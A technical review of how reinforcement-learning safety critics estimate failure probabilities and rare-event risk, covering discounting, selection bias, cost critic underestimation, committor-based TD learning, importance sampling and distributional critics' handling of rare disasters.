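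Jang and colleagues illustrated the formula on a small grid they could solve exactly. An agent moves in the direction of an arrow with probability 0.6. Otherwise it stays put or slips to one of the other neighbouring squares, with probability 0.1 for each outcome. It fails if it enters a forbidden square or leaves the map. The true survival curves from three starting squares eventually fell at the same rate, which matched $\lambda$.

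On larger problems, a neural network has to learn $\lambda$ and $\varphi$ from data. The training method fixes the highest value of $\varphi$ at 1 and doesn't learn $c$. Engineers can still compare two states, because $c$ cancels out, but they need a measured survival rate to turn $\varphi$ into a probability. The effect of a small error in $\lambda$ also grows with the horizon. If the network learns $\lambda = 0.9995$ for the robot whose true $\lambda$ is 0.999, the predicted chance of failing within 1,000 steps is 39% instead of 63%.

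In four simulated control tasks, Jang and colleagues' method balanced reward and safety better than three other methods, which they attribute to more accurate safety estimates. But the comparison measures only reward and the number of steps before failure, so a critic that ranked actions well but gave inaccurate failure probabilities could have done equally well.

Another method keeps the discount and divides out its effect afterwards. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study agents that have to reach a goal without entering an unsafe area. Their critic estimates the probability of success, so here the discount makes failure look more likely than it is. Suppose a robot succeeds on 90% of its runs and each success takes 100 steps. With a discount of 0.99, each success counts for only $0.99^{100}$, or 0.37, and the critic outputs $0.9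 \times 0.37 = 0.33$. Read as a probability of success, this implies a 67% chance of failure, but the true chance is 10%.

Pan and colleagues call the 0.37 a compensation factor. In general it is the average of $\gamma^T$ over the successful runs, where $T$ is now the number of steps to the goal:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{\text{discounted output}}{\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T \mid \text{success}]}$$

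A second network learns a correction factor from runs that reach the goal. The method was tested on FrozenLake, a small standard problem in which an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. Measured against the true success probabilities, the corrected estimates were better calibrated and much less pessimistic than the uncorrected ones.

An exact but uncorrected critic never outputs more than the true success probability, so engineers can use its output as a safe lower limit. The correction removes this guarantee. Dividing also magnifies the critic's errors. If the goal is 1,000 steps away, the divisor is about 0.00004, and an error of 0.00001 in the critic's output changes the estimated probability by about 23 percentage points.

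The same correction would be hard to use on a critic that predicts failures, because the factor would have to come from failed runs, and there may be almost none to learn from. The correction also recovers the probability of ever failing, with no time limit. For the robot with the constant risk, it would turn the 9% into 100%, when the engineer wanted 63%.

### Choosing the action that looks safest

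A critic without a discount still makes errors. Even if these cancel out on average, a robot that uses the critic to choose its actions will tend to choose the ones with optimistic errors. Suppose it has ten possible actions, each with a true failure probability of 5%. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so they are right on average. But the lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. If the robot takes the action with the lowest estimate, that estimate averages

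$$5\% - 1.54 \times 2\% \approx 1.9\%$$

The chosen action still fails 5% of the time, so its estimate is less than half the true probability.

The bias grows with the number of actions. The expected lowest estimate is 0.5% with 50 actions and about zero with 100. Choosing among this many actions is realistic, since Bharadhwaj and colleagues' agents draw up to 100 candidate actions at each step and take the one with the lowest estimated failure probability. The bias is smaller if the errors are correlated, which is likely when one network rates similar actions. With a correlation of 0.75, the expected lowest of ten estimates is 3.5%. The bias is also smaller if one action is so much safer than the rest that the robot chooses it regardless of the errors.

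Jang and colleagues may have run into this problem with a real robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. At each step the arm's policy proposed 50 actions and the critic ranked them by safety. Higher-ranked actions generally led to more successes and fewer accidents, except for the top-ranked action. Taking the tenth-ranked action worked best, although they ran only 20 trials for each rank they tried. They explain that the top-ranked action is more likely to be unlike anything in the training data. A critic's errors are probably largest for unfamiliar actions, so choosing the action with the best score tends to select one whose safety the critic overestimates.

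A calibration test on randomly chosen actions would miss this bias. Testers need to compare the critic's estimates for the actions the robot takes because of the critic with the outcomes of those actions.

TD learning can also build the bias into the critic itself. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the cost critic updates each estimate towards a target that includes the lowest estimate among the next actions. If that estimate is too low, so is the target, and the error passes back to earlier states. If every step added the same shortfall, then with a discount of 0.99 the total would grow to 99 times the shortfall from one step, so an error of 0.01 percentage points per step would become about one percentage point.

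### Checking cost critics against real runs

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias in practice. Their agents use a cost critic, which estimates the total discounted cost of a run instead of a failure probability. An agent incurs costs when, for example, it enters a hazard or breaks a speed limit. It must maximize its reward while keeping its average cost below a set threshold.

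Gao and colleagues tested two well-known ways of training such agents. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) changes the policy in small steps, each chosen to keep the predicted cost within the limit. The PID Lagrangian method subtracts a penalty for costs from the reward, and raises the penalty when costs are too high. To find the true cost, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes and averaged the discounted costs. With both methods, the critics' estimates were consistently and significantly below these averages across a range of environments. The paper plots the gaps over the course of training but doesn't give an average size for each environment.

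A test of 1,000 episodes works here because the agents incur costs often. The usual limit in these experiments was 25 per episode.

Gao and colleagues argue that both methods produce a bias similar to the bias from picking the lowest estimate in a list. They reason that whenever the policy exceeds the limit, it moves towards actions with low estimated costs, including those the critic underestimates. Their measurements fit this explanation but don't rule out others, such as the critic lagging behind a policy that keeps changing.

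Their correction, called MICE, keeps a memory of states in which the agent recently incurred costs, and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It increases the weight of this extra cost when the critic's estimates are lower than the costs measured in runs of the current policy, and reduces it when they are higher. In tests, the bias came close to zero. The agents also broke their cost limits less often, and their rewards were generally similar to or better than those of the other methods.

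Gao and colleagues tried two simpler remedies, and neither worked as well. One was to train two critics and use the higher estimate. This reduced the bias in both environments where they tried it but didn't remove it, because the critics' errors remained correlated. The other was to add a fixed amount to the cost everywhere. This lowered the rewards, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, so it matters where a critic raises its estimates.

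MICE depends on repeatedly measuring the true cost during training, but a robot that fails once in a million runs provides almost no failures to measure.

### Overestimating on purpose

The main argument for a critic that leans towards overestimating danger is that an overestimate only makes the robot miss a safe action, whereas an underestimate may lead it into danger. Gao and colleagues point out that agents tend to choose high-reward actions that wrongly look safe, so underestimates lead directly to violations.

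Bharadhwaj and colleagues train their critic to do this. As well as reducing the usual TD error, training raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for the actions in the stored data. A weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of this push. For a single update, in a simple case where the critic can give each action its own value, minimizing their objective gives

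$$Q(s,a) = B(s,a) + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

where $B(s,a)$ is the ordinary TD target, $\pi(a)$ is how often the policy chooses the action in that state, and $\beta(a)$ is how often it appears in the data. Suppose the target is 2% and $\alpha$ is 0.05. If the policy chooses an action three times as often as it appears in the data, the estimate is 12%. If the policy chooses it half as often, the estimate is −0.5%, which can't be a probability at all.

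Averaged over the actions the policy chooses, these shifts are never negative, so the critic errs towards caution overall. But their size depends on how far the policy has moved from the data, regardless of how dangerous the action is. A buyer therefore can't use the 12% to judge whether the robot drops fewer glasses than a person.

The threshold in this method varies with the agent's recent failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set it to $(1-\gamma)(\chi - F)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\chi$ is the permitted failure rate and $F$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. With a permitted rate of 3%, a discount factor of 0.99 and no recent failures, the threshold is 0.03%. If the agent has recently failed more often than permitted, the threshold is negative. Every valid probability then exceeds it, so the agent takes the action with the lowest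 estimated probability of failure.

The method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance, in simulated tasks that included navigation, pushing and walking. Lowering the permitted failure rate led to fewer failures but slower learning. Quite a few failures occurred even with a permitted rate of zero, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training. A critic can therefore underestimate danger even when it is trained to overestimate it.

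They also prove an upper limit on the failure probability after each policy update, which holds with high probability:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and $\Delta$ is the average amount of deliberate overestimation, so more overestimation lowers the limit. The last term accounts for the change in policy, where $\delta$ is the size of the permitted change and $\epsilon$ is the largest effect, over all states, that one action from the new policy has on the expected failures. This term can easily make the limit useless. Gao and colleagues, who prove a similar result, use a discount factor of 0.99 and a permitted change of 0.01. With those values the term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$, so it exceeds 1 unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.0007.

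Another cautious approach is to train several critics and raise the estimate when they disagree. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for offline learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded runs. It adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average of the critics' cost estimates. The same can be done with probabilities. If five critics estimate the chance of failure at 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%, the average is 4% and the standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points. Adding two standard deviations gives 6.8%.

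Disagreement among the critics is a useful warning sign, but the 6.8% isn't a statistical confidence limit. All the critics are trained on the same data, so they may all give estimates near zero for the same danger.

Guo and colleagues treat costs more cautiously than rewards. A reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, but the method compares the cost estimate with a fixed budget to decide whether to increase reward or reduce costs. If the estimate is too low, the agent keeps pursuing reward when it is already over budget.

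An overly cautious agent can lose most of its reward. Guo and colleagues compared their method, DRCORL, with CPQ, an earlier method that assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions. In their results, a reward of 0 matches the worst run in the data and 1 matches the best. A cost below 1 is within the limit.

| Simulated robot | CPQ reward | CPQ cost | DRCORL reward | DRCORL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
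| Ant | −1.01 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71 | 14.7 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Walker2D | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

CPQ stayed within the cost limit with the Walker2D robot but earned almost no reward, and with the Ant it did much worse than the worst recorded run. With the HalfCheetah its cost was nearly fifteen times the limit, so its caution didn't even make it reliably safe. DRCORL is also cautious about costs, and the methods differ in other ways, so some of the gap between them may not come from their cost critics.

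### The actions that nobody tries

When a safety critic overestimates the danger of an action and blocks it, the robot never collects the data that could correct the estimate, so the estimate can stay too high indefinitely. The critic can learn from an underestimate, because the robot takes the action and eventually fails.

Suppose a robot considers 1,000 actions. Its safety critic gives 900 of them a 1% probability of failure and the other 100 a 20% probability, and it blocks any action above 10%. The robot takes the 900 actions, and nine fail, as predicted. The log has no outcomes for the 100 blocked actions, whose true failure rate could be 2% or 60%. A reliability diagram made from this log would have a single point, on the diagonal, and would not show whether the 20% estimates were accurate.

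Srinivasan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by training the critic in the practice environment, where the robot deliberately takes actions with estimates just below the threshold to provide data on the closest decisions. But the training runs still mostly leave out actions above the threshold. The robot then uses the same critic on a harder task. When that task was to turn a cube further in a robotic hand, the robot could be overly cautious. It dropped the cube less often than a robot without a critic, but it also did the task less well. Estimates that were too high could explain this, though the experiment didn't measure the risk of the blocked actions.

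This critic's estimates also depend on the robot still being blocked from actions whose estimated risk is above the threshold. If an engineer later raises the threshold, the robot will take riskier actions, and an estimate that used to be correct may be too low.

Reliability diagrams would reveal many of these errors, but none of the six teams discussed above includes one in its main results. Gao and colleagues, who checked average costs, and Pan and colleagues, who checked success probabilities on FrozenLake, come closest. Most of the other experiments measure how much reward the agents earn and how often they fail. Those results can show that a critic is useful, but a critic with good rankings and a well-tuned threshold would pass the same tests even if its probabilities were wrong.

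To make such a diagram, a tester would fix the critic, policy, threshold and time horizon, then record one estimate from each run. Recording an estimate at every step would be misleading, because all the estimates in a run share one outcome, so a failure after 500 steps would count as 500 failures. A discounted critic needs two checks. Comparing its estimates with the average of $\gamma^T$ shows whether it has learned its target, and comparing them with the share of runs that fail shows whether that target is the probability the engineer wants. For the robot with constant risk, a critic that outputs 9% passes the first check but fails the second, since 63% of thousand-step runs end in failure.

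Testing the blocked actions requires carrying some of them out. If the critic's estimate of their failure probability is 20%, 14 independent trials without a failure are enough to reject that estimate at the 95% level. But if the estimate is correct, 14 trials will cause about three failures on average. Those failures do little harm in a simulator, but they could be unacceptable with a real car.

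## Can failure probabilities be learned from data with almost no failures?

Failure probabilities can be learned from data with almost no failures in two situations. If a system fails through a series of small steps, a learner can estimate the probability of each step separately and combine the estimates, without ever recording a complete failure. If earlier versions of the system failed often, testers can use those failures to decide where to look for failures in the final version. Each method depends on a condition that may be false without the data revealing it.

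### Measuring one step at a time

Suppose we rate the robot's hold on a glass from 0 to 6. At 0 the robot has put the glass down safely, at 6 the glass is on the floor, and levels 1 to 5 are increasingly loose grips. At each step the grip gets one level worse with probability 10% and one level better with probability 90%. The robot starts at level 1.

The chance of reaching the bad end before the good one is known as the *committor*, a term from chemistry, where the two ends are usually two forms of a molecule. Here it satisfies

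$$q(i) = 0.1\,q(i+1) + 0.9\,q(i-1)$$

with $q(0) = 0$ and $q(6) = 1$. This is the equation of a safety critic without a discount. Weare and Dinner (2026), in *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data*, describe the committor in the same way, as an undiscounted value function with a reward of 1 at one end and 0 everywhere else. With a good end, the equation has only one solution even without a discount, and eventual failure is no longer certain, because the run stops once the glass is safe.

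To drop the glass, the robot has to get through every level. From level 1 it reaches level 2 before level 0 with probability 10%. From level 2, let $h$ be the chance of reaching level 3 before level 0. The robot may go there directly, or recover to level 1, slip back to level 2 and try again, so

$$h = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times h$$

which gives 11.0%. The same reasoning gives 11.1% for each of the last three levels. Multiplying the five conditional probabilities gives the chance of a drop:

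$$0.1 \times 0.1099 \times 0.1110 \times 0.1111 \times 0.1111 \approx 0.000015$$

or about 1 in 66,000. Estimating this by counting drops, with a relative standard error of 20%, would take about 1.7 million trips. Measuring the steps separately takes about 1,300 steps from each of the five levels, or 6,600 steps in total, and they can all come from different trips.

About 130 of the steps from level 5 end with a broken glass, so the method needs some failures. But an engineer can produce them by starting the robot at level 5 instead of waiting for it to get there by itself.

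### How much data this saves

Temporal-difference learning combines steps in this way even when there are many routes to failure. Least-squares TD is the easiest version to analyse. With a finite list of states, it counts how often each state led to each of the others, puts these frequencies into the equations for $q$, and solves them all at once.

Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, compared this method with Monte Carlo counting. One of their examples is a row of $n$ states with a good end and a bad end. The system tends to settle at either end or in the middle, and it rarely crosses the regions between. We can use their transition rule to work out how much data each method needs for a relative standard error of 20%, starting next to the good end:

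| States | Chance of reaching the bad end first | Full runs needed for counting | Single steps needed for least-squares TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 4,200 | 106,000 | 117,000 |
| 80 | 1 in 3.6 million | 89 million | 500,000 |

Doubling the number of states makes counting more than 800 times as expensive, but least-squares TD only about four times.

Their theorem covers many other systems. For a large number $M$ of observed transitions, it says that

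$$\frac{\text{variance of the estimate}}{q^2} \le \frac{K n^3}{M}$$

where $K$ doesn't depend on $n$. Dividing by $q^2$ makes this a statement about relative error. The data needed for a given relative accuracy therefore grow at most like $n^3$, even when counting needs exponentially more.

The result is better than standard theory suggests because the error in the observed frequency of a rare transition is itself small. The theory allows for the worst possible pattern of small errors in the transition frequencies, which solving the equations could multiply by a factor as large as the waiting time for the event.

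The theorem has three conditions. The data must include enough transitions from every state. Any state must be reachable from any other through steps that are each reasonably likely, however long the route. Long jumps must be very rare. A robot whose grip loosens gradually could meet these conditions, but not one whose motor can fail without warning and drop the glass from a perfect grip. That failure is a single rare step, so someone has to observe it often enough to measure its probability.

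### Missing steps and hidden causes

An ordinary log of the system's behaviour usually violates the first condition. A competent robot spends nearly all its time with a firm grip, so the log may contain no steps from levels 4 and 5. Cheng and Weare tested this by sampling starting states at their natural frequencies. The error of least-squares TD then grew exponentially with $n$, as the error of counting does. With 80 states and 5.12 million observed steps, the method usually gave no answer. The rarest states would each have been a starting point only about 1.5 times on average, so there was a good chance that at least one was missing.

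The estimate can also be wrong when the state leaves out a cause of failure, because that cause can make the steps depend on each other. Suppose a robot drops a glass only after three slips in a row, and that the 10% of glasses that are greasy always slip while the rest never do. An engineer who estimates the chance of each slip using a fresh glass multiplies three 10% chances to get 1 in 1,000, but the true chance of a drop is 1 in 10. More data of the same kind won't improve the estimate.

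If the state contained everything relevant, the learner would get the same committor from short transitions as from long ones. Weare and Dinner therefore recommend varying the length to test for missing information. With the greasy glasses, recording all three slips together would reveal the problem. But longer transitions also make the method more like ordinary counting, and it becomes ordinary counting when each transition lasts until the end of the run.

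The theorem doesn't cover neural networks either. It assumes a finite list of states with a separate value for each, and Cheng and Weare leave other cases to future work. A robot with cameras may never see exactly the same state twice, so its critic has to generalize from similar ones. Efficient learning requires many starting points in rarely visited states, but Weare and Dinner warn that training on such a sample can diverge in the worst case when a network learns from its own estimates. The theorem also assumes a fixed policy, so it doesn't address the bias that arises when a robot picks the action with the lowest estimated probability of failure.

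### Checks against long simulations

Atmospheric scientists have tried the method with neural networks. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex circles the Arctic. It breaks down about once every two years, which warms the stratosphere by about 50°C within days and can bring severe cold further south. *Predicting rare events using neural networks and short-trajectory data* (Strahan, Finkel and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on ten-day runs of a simplified model with 75 variables, where a strong vortex takes more than 1,000 days on average to become a weak one. The network estimated the chance that the vortex would reach the weak state before the strong one.

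To check the estimates, they ran the model for 500,000 days, grouped the states by the network's forecast and recorded how often each group reached the weak state first. This test, called a reliability diagram, was missing from most of the work on safety critics. Ten networks trained on separate data all gave forecasts close to the observed frequencies. Training worked well partly because the program kept adding starting points where the network's estimates violated the equation most, which was in the region between the two states.

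The experiment is better evidence that the method is well calibrated than that it needs little data. The final training set had 270,000 pairs of ten-day runs, or up to 5.4 million simulated days, about eleven times the length of the run used to check the method. The error measure was also an absolute difference averaged over forecasts from 0 to 1, so errors in very small probabilities barely affect it.

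*Learning forecasts of rare stratospheric transitions from short simulations* (Finkel, Webber and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same model, had similar limits. It used 500,000 runs of 20 days each, with starting points taken from a long simulation that already contained many breakdowns. Such a simulation wouldn't be available for a system that takes too much computation to simulate for long. The estimates tended to be too high for vortices of middling strength, though longer runs and more data reduced the error. Finkel, Webber and colleagues acknowledge that direct simulation takes less computation for a forecast from one starting state if the event isn't too rare. Their method's advantage is that it gives forecasts for every state at once.

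Work on proteins gives better evidence that the method can save time. In *Long-timescale predictions from short-trajectory data*, Strahan, Antoszewski and colleagues (2020) studied trp-cage, a small protein that takes about 4 microseconds to fold and 12 to unfold. Their simulations lasted at most 0.03 microseconds each and totalled 30 microseconds. Even so, their committors agreed well with published results, some of which came from a single simulation of 208 microseconds. They needed other sampling methods to find good starting points.

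The estimates that save the most simulation time are the hardest to check. Weare and Dinner report a study that used 94 microseconds of simulation to estimate that a pair of insulin molecules takes about 100 milliseconds to separate. The simulation covered about a thousandth of the expected wait for one separation, so it would be hard to run it long enough to compare the estimate with observed frequencies.

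### Failures from weaker agents

The other approach starts with data from systems that fail more often. Uesato and colleagues used it on the simulated humanoid described earlier. After training, the humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for a predictor to learn from. But earlier versions had fallen much more often, and their falls had been recorded during training.

They trained a network on the last 200,000 episodes of this record to predict the probability of a fall from the humanoid's starting pose, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise added to its movements. They could then use it to estimate how likely the finished agent was to fall without having seen it fall. This works if the same poses are difficult for the early and late versions, even if the late version falls from them far less often.

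To find a failure, they drew 10,000 starting poses at random, ran the agent only from the one with the highest forecast, and repeated this with new poses until it fell. They did the same in a driving simulator, where the agent had to follow a randomly generated track without hitting a wall. The median results over five agents in each case were:

| Agent | Episodes to find a failure at random | Episodes with the predictor |
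|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |

For the humanoid, this reduced the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, repeating the starting poses that had caused falls in training, took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall. For one agent it found none, because the agent had learned to handle those poses but could still fall from others.

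### From chosen tests to a failure rate

Finding a fall in 33 episodes doesn't mean that the agent falls once in 33 episodes, because the tester chose the hardest poses. Importance sampling corrects for this choice. Let $f(x)$ be the predictor's output for starting condition $x$. Uesato and colleagues draw a starting condition at random, accept it for testing with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and otherwise draw another. This costs little, since they run the agent only from accepted conditions. After $T$ tests, the estimated failure rate is

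$$\hat{p} = \frac{Z}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{y_t}{\sqrt{f(x_t)}}$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if test $t$ ended in failure and 0 if it didn't, and $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over ordinary starting conditions. A condition that appears in the tests ten times as often as in normal use gets a weight of one tenth, so the two effects cancel out.

Testing in proportion to the square root of $f$ gives the most precise estimate if the predictor is exact. Testing in proportion to $f$ itself would put too many tests on the riskiest conditions and too few on the others.

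For example, suppose 10% of a robot's trips cross a wet floor, where it drops the glass once in 1,000 trips. On dry floors it drops the glass once in 100,000 trips, so its overall rate is 10.9 drops per 100,000 trips. The predictor puts the risk at 81% on wet floors and 1% on dry ones. Both numbers are far too high, but they correctly rank wet floors as riskier. Their square roots are 0.9 and 0.1, so a wet trip is nine times as likely to be accepted for testing as a dry one. Because dry trips are nine times as common, half the tests take place on wet floors.

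In 100,000 tests, we would expect 50 drops on wet floors and 0.5 on dry ones. The average $Z$ is 0.18, so each drop on a wet floor gets a weight of $0.18/0.9 = 0.2$ and each drop on a dry floor gets a weight of $0.18/0.1 = 1.8$. The weighted total is $50 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1.8 = 10.9$, which is the true rate per 100,000 tests. Random testing would also give the right answer on average, but it would rely on about 11 drops instead of 50.

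If the predictor's outputs were all a hundred times lower, the tests and the estimate would not change, because a wet trip would still be nine times as likely to be accepted. Uesato and colleagues make the same point about their humanoid. A predictor trained on weaker agents may greatly overestimate how often the final agent falls, but it is still useful if it ranks the poses correctly by risk. Even a badly calibrated predictor can help produce an unbiased failure rate, because the rate is calculated from observed failures. If the predictor gets the order right but the ratios wrong, the estimate is still correct on average, though it may take more tests to become precise.

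They compared the estimates with failure rates measured in 20 million random episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for the driving agent. Their method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. For the driving agent, their method needed 750 episodes, compared with 11,000 for random testing.

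The method also helped in choosing between 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. Random testing couldn't rank 36 of them because they never fell. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The choice mattered because the versions didn't become steadily safer during training, and the last one wasn't the best.

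### Failures that the predictor doesn't expect

Importance sampling can do worse than random testing when the final agent fails in a new way. Suppose the finished robot has learned to walk faster, and now drops the glass one time in ten when a cat is in its path. A cat is in its path on one trip in 1,000, so this adds 10 drops per 100,000 trips and brings the true rate to about 20.9. The slower versions always stepped around the cat, so the predictor has learned to estimate the risk of a drop on these trips as one in 100 million.

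The square root of that is one in 10,000, so the tester almost never accepts a trip with a cat. An evaluation of 100,000 tests has only about a 0.6% chance of including a drop caused by the cat. In the other 99.4% of evaluations, the estimate is around 10.9, about half the true rate. When such a drop does occur, its weight of 1,800 makes the estimate nearly 90 times too high. The average over a great many evaluations is still correct, but hardly any single estimate is close to the true rate.

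The tester could not tell from a typical evaluation that the estimate was too low. The evaluation would contain about 50 drops, all on wet or dry floors without a cat, and the standard error calculated from them would be small. By contrast, 100,000 random trips would include about 100 with a cat and about ten drops caused by the cat. If the predictor gave trips with a cat a risk of exactly zero, the tester would never run them, and the estimate would be too low even when averaged over many evaluations.

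Uesato and colleagues give three reasons to think this was less of a problem for their agents. Predictors trained on weaker agents usually overestimate risk. For the humanoid, they used a type of network that gives higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data. And if the predictor had badly underestimated some common type of failure, the estimates wouldn't have settled near the measured rate so quickly.

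As a safeguard, they suggest running random tests alongside the chosen ones and using the random result if it includes at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of tests, and it would detect the failure involving the cat, but not a new type of failure that occurs once in a billion trips. For failures that rare, the tester has to assume that the weaker agents failed in similar ways.

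### Learning from near misses

When there are no weaker agents to learn from, a tester may be able to use runs that come close to failure. *Splitting* methods run many copies of a system and rank them by how close each one came to failing. For example, a program might run 100 copies, discard the ten that stayed furthest from failure, and replace them with new runs that branch off from the others partway through. As with the robot's grip, the small probability is calculated as a product of larger ones. Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.9, so 131 rounds are enough to reach one in a million.

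The ranking needs a score for how close a run is to failure. Uesato and colleagues ruled out similar methods for their agents because an episode showed only whether the agent had failed, not how close it had come. A committor could provide that score. *Approximating committor functions* (Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre, 2026) notes that it gives the smallest statistical error for both splitting and importance sampling. However, anyone who knew the committor exactly would already have the failure probability.

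They therefore alternate between the two tasks. A rough committor guides the splitting, the new runs supply more examples of the transition, and the network learns a better committor from them. The process needs only definitions of the two end states to start. So far they have tested it only on two-dimensional problems chosen to illustrate the method.

Climate scientists use similar methods to estimate the chance that the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards, will collapse. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a review of early warnings for such events, reports that a machine-learned committor made one splitting algorithm more efficient and more accurate. Estimating the committor is still difficult in larger models. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) proposes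 a score learned from data that behaves more like the committor than two earlier scores did, even as the event becomes rarer. The paper still describes limited knowledge of the committor as the main obstacle to improving the algorithm further.

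## Do distributional critics get the bad tail right?

Distributional critics often mispredict the bad tail, meaning the worst outcomes in the distribution. In the most direct test so far, critics predicted trade-offs in risk between two actions, and most of the largest ones didn't exist. One popular design can't represent a disaster much rarer than 1%. Researchers have built critics that model the tail more carefully, but they have mostly tested whether agents behave more safely, which doesn't show whether the predicted tail is accurate.

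### Three ways to store a distribution

In a variant of the earlier robot example, the shortcut loses 900 points on one trip in 200, instead of one in 100, and earns 100 points on the rest. The longer route still earns 90. A critic must represent the shortcut's distribution of returns with a limited set of numbers, and three designs are common.

C51, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos proposed in 2017, fixes 51 evenly spaced outcomes and learns the probability of each. If the outcomes run from −900 to 100 in steps of 20, C51 can give −900 and 100 their exact probabilities, 0.5% and 99.5%. But the engineer has to choose the range in advance, and with this range C51 would record a loss of 5,000 points as a loss of 900.

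Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, proposed the reverse. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, fixes the probabilities and learns the outcomes. It stores $N$ equally weighted outcomes, each of which estimates a quantile, the value that a given share of returns falls below. The shares are

$$\tau_i = \frac{2i-1}{2N}$$

so with 51 quantiles the lowest is at 1/102, or 0.98%, and the next at 2.94%.

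An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes a probability level as input and outputs the matching quantile, so an engineer can query it at any level, such as 0.1%, rather than only at those on a fixed list. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) draws the training levels uniformly between 0 and 1. Only about one draw in 200 falls below 0.5%, so the network gets little training there.

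Users often summarize the bad tail by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. For the worst share $\beta$ of returns, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^\beta F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the quantile at share $u$. For costs, it is the average of the highest values instead. To get the 10% CVaR from QR-DQN, a program averages about the lowest five of the 51 quantiles. With an IQN, it draws levels between 0 and 10% and averages the outputs. With C51, it starts at the worst outcome and works upwards until it has covered 10% of the probability.

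On the shortcut, one in twenty of the worst 10% of trips loses 900 points and the others earn 100, so the 10% CVaR is 50. An agent that maximizes CVaR would take the longer route, even though the shortcut has the higher average. But the probability of failure can't be worked out from a CVaR of 50, because the CVaR would be the same if the worst tenth of trips all earned 50 points and nothing ever broke.

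Moghimi and Ku (2025) also warn, in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures for Online and Offline*, that many agents apply the same CVaR level at every step, which doesn't generally minimize the risk of the whole run. For example, if the robot enters a wet kitchen on one trip in ten, the worst 10% of outcomes from the kitchen make up only 1% of all trips.

### Disasters too rare to register

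QR-DQN with 51 quantiles can't represent the shortcut's disaster. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, quantile TD learning updates each quantile $\theta_i$ by

$$\theta_i(s) \leftarrow \theta_i(s) + \alpha\,[\tau_i - b_i]$$

where $b_i$ is the share of the targets $r + \gamma\theta_j(s')$ that lie below $\theta_i(s)$. For the lowest quantile, a disaster lowers the estimate by $0.99\alpha$ and an ordinary trip raises it by $0.0098\alpha$. The estimate therefore stays low only if disasters happen on at least 0.98% of trips. At 0.5%, the ordinary trips outweigh them, and all 51 quantiles settle at 100. The critic's CVaR is then 100 instead of 50, and a cautious agent takes the shortcut.

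The size of the disaster makes no difference, because the update depends only on whether a target is below the estimate, not on how far below. A loss of nine million points would be missed in the same way. Dabney and colleagues also use a smoothed update in which small distances matter. With a smoothing width of one point, the lowest quantile would settle at about 99.5, which barely reflects the disaster.

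The critic overestimates the probability of disasters that are slightly more common. If the shortcut fails on 1% of trips, the lowest quantile settles at −900. That quantile represents 1/51 of all trips, so the critic predicts a disaster on about 2% of them.

TD learning can make small omissions add up. Suppose a route has 100 slippery spots, each with a 0.5% chance of a 900-point loss that ends the trip. The chance of a disaster somewhere on the route is 39%. At the last spot, all 51 quantiles settle at 100. At the spot before it, the critic learns from those quantiles, which omit the danger ahead, and that spot's own 0.5% risk is again too small to move any quantile. The same happens at every earlier spot, so at the start of the route the critic predicts no chance of disaster. With exact training and no discount, C51 would pass the probabilities back from spot to spot and predict the correct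 39%.

This is an extreme case of a known theoretical problem. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2024) proves that the method converges when each state has its own estimates. But there may be several points it can converge to, and these only approximate the true distribution.

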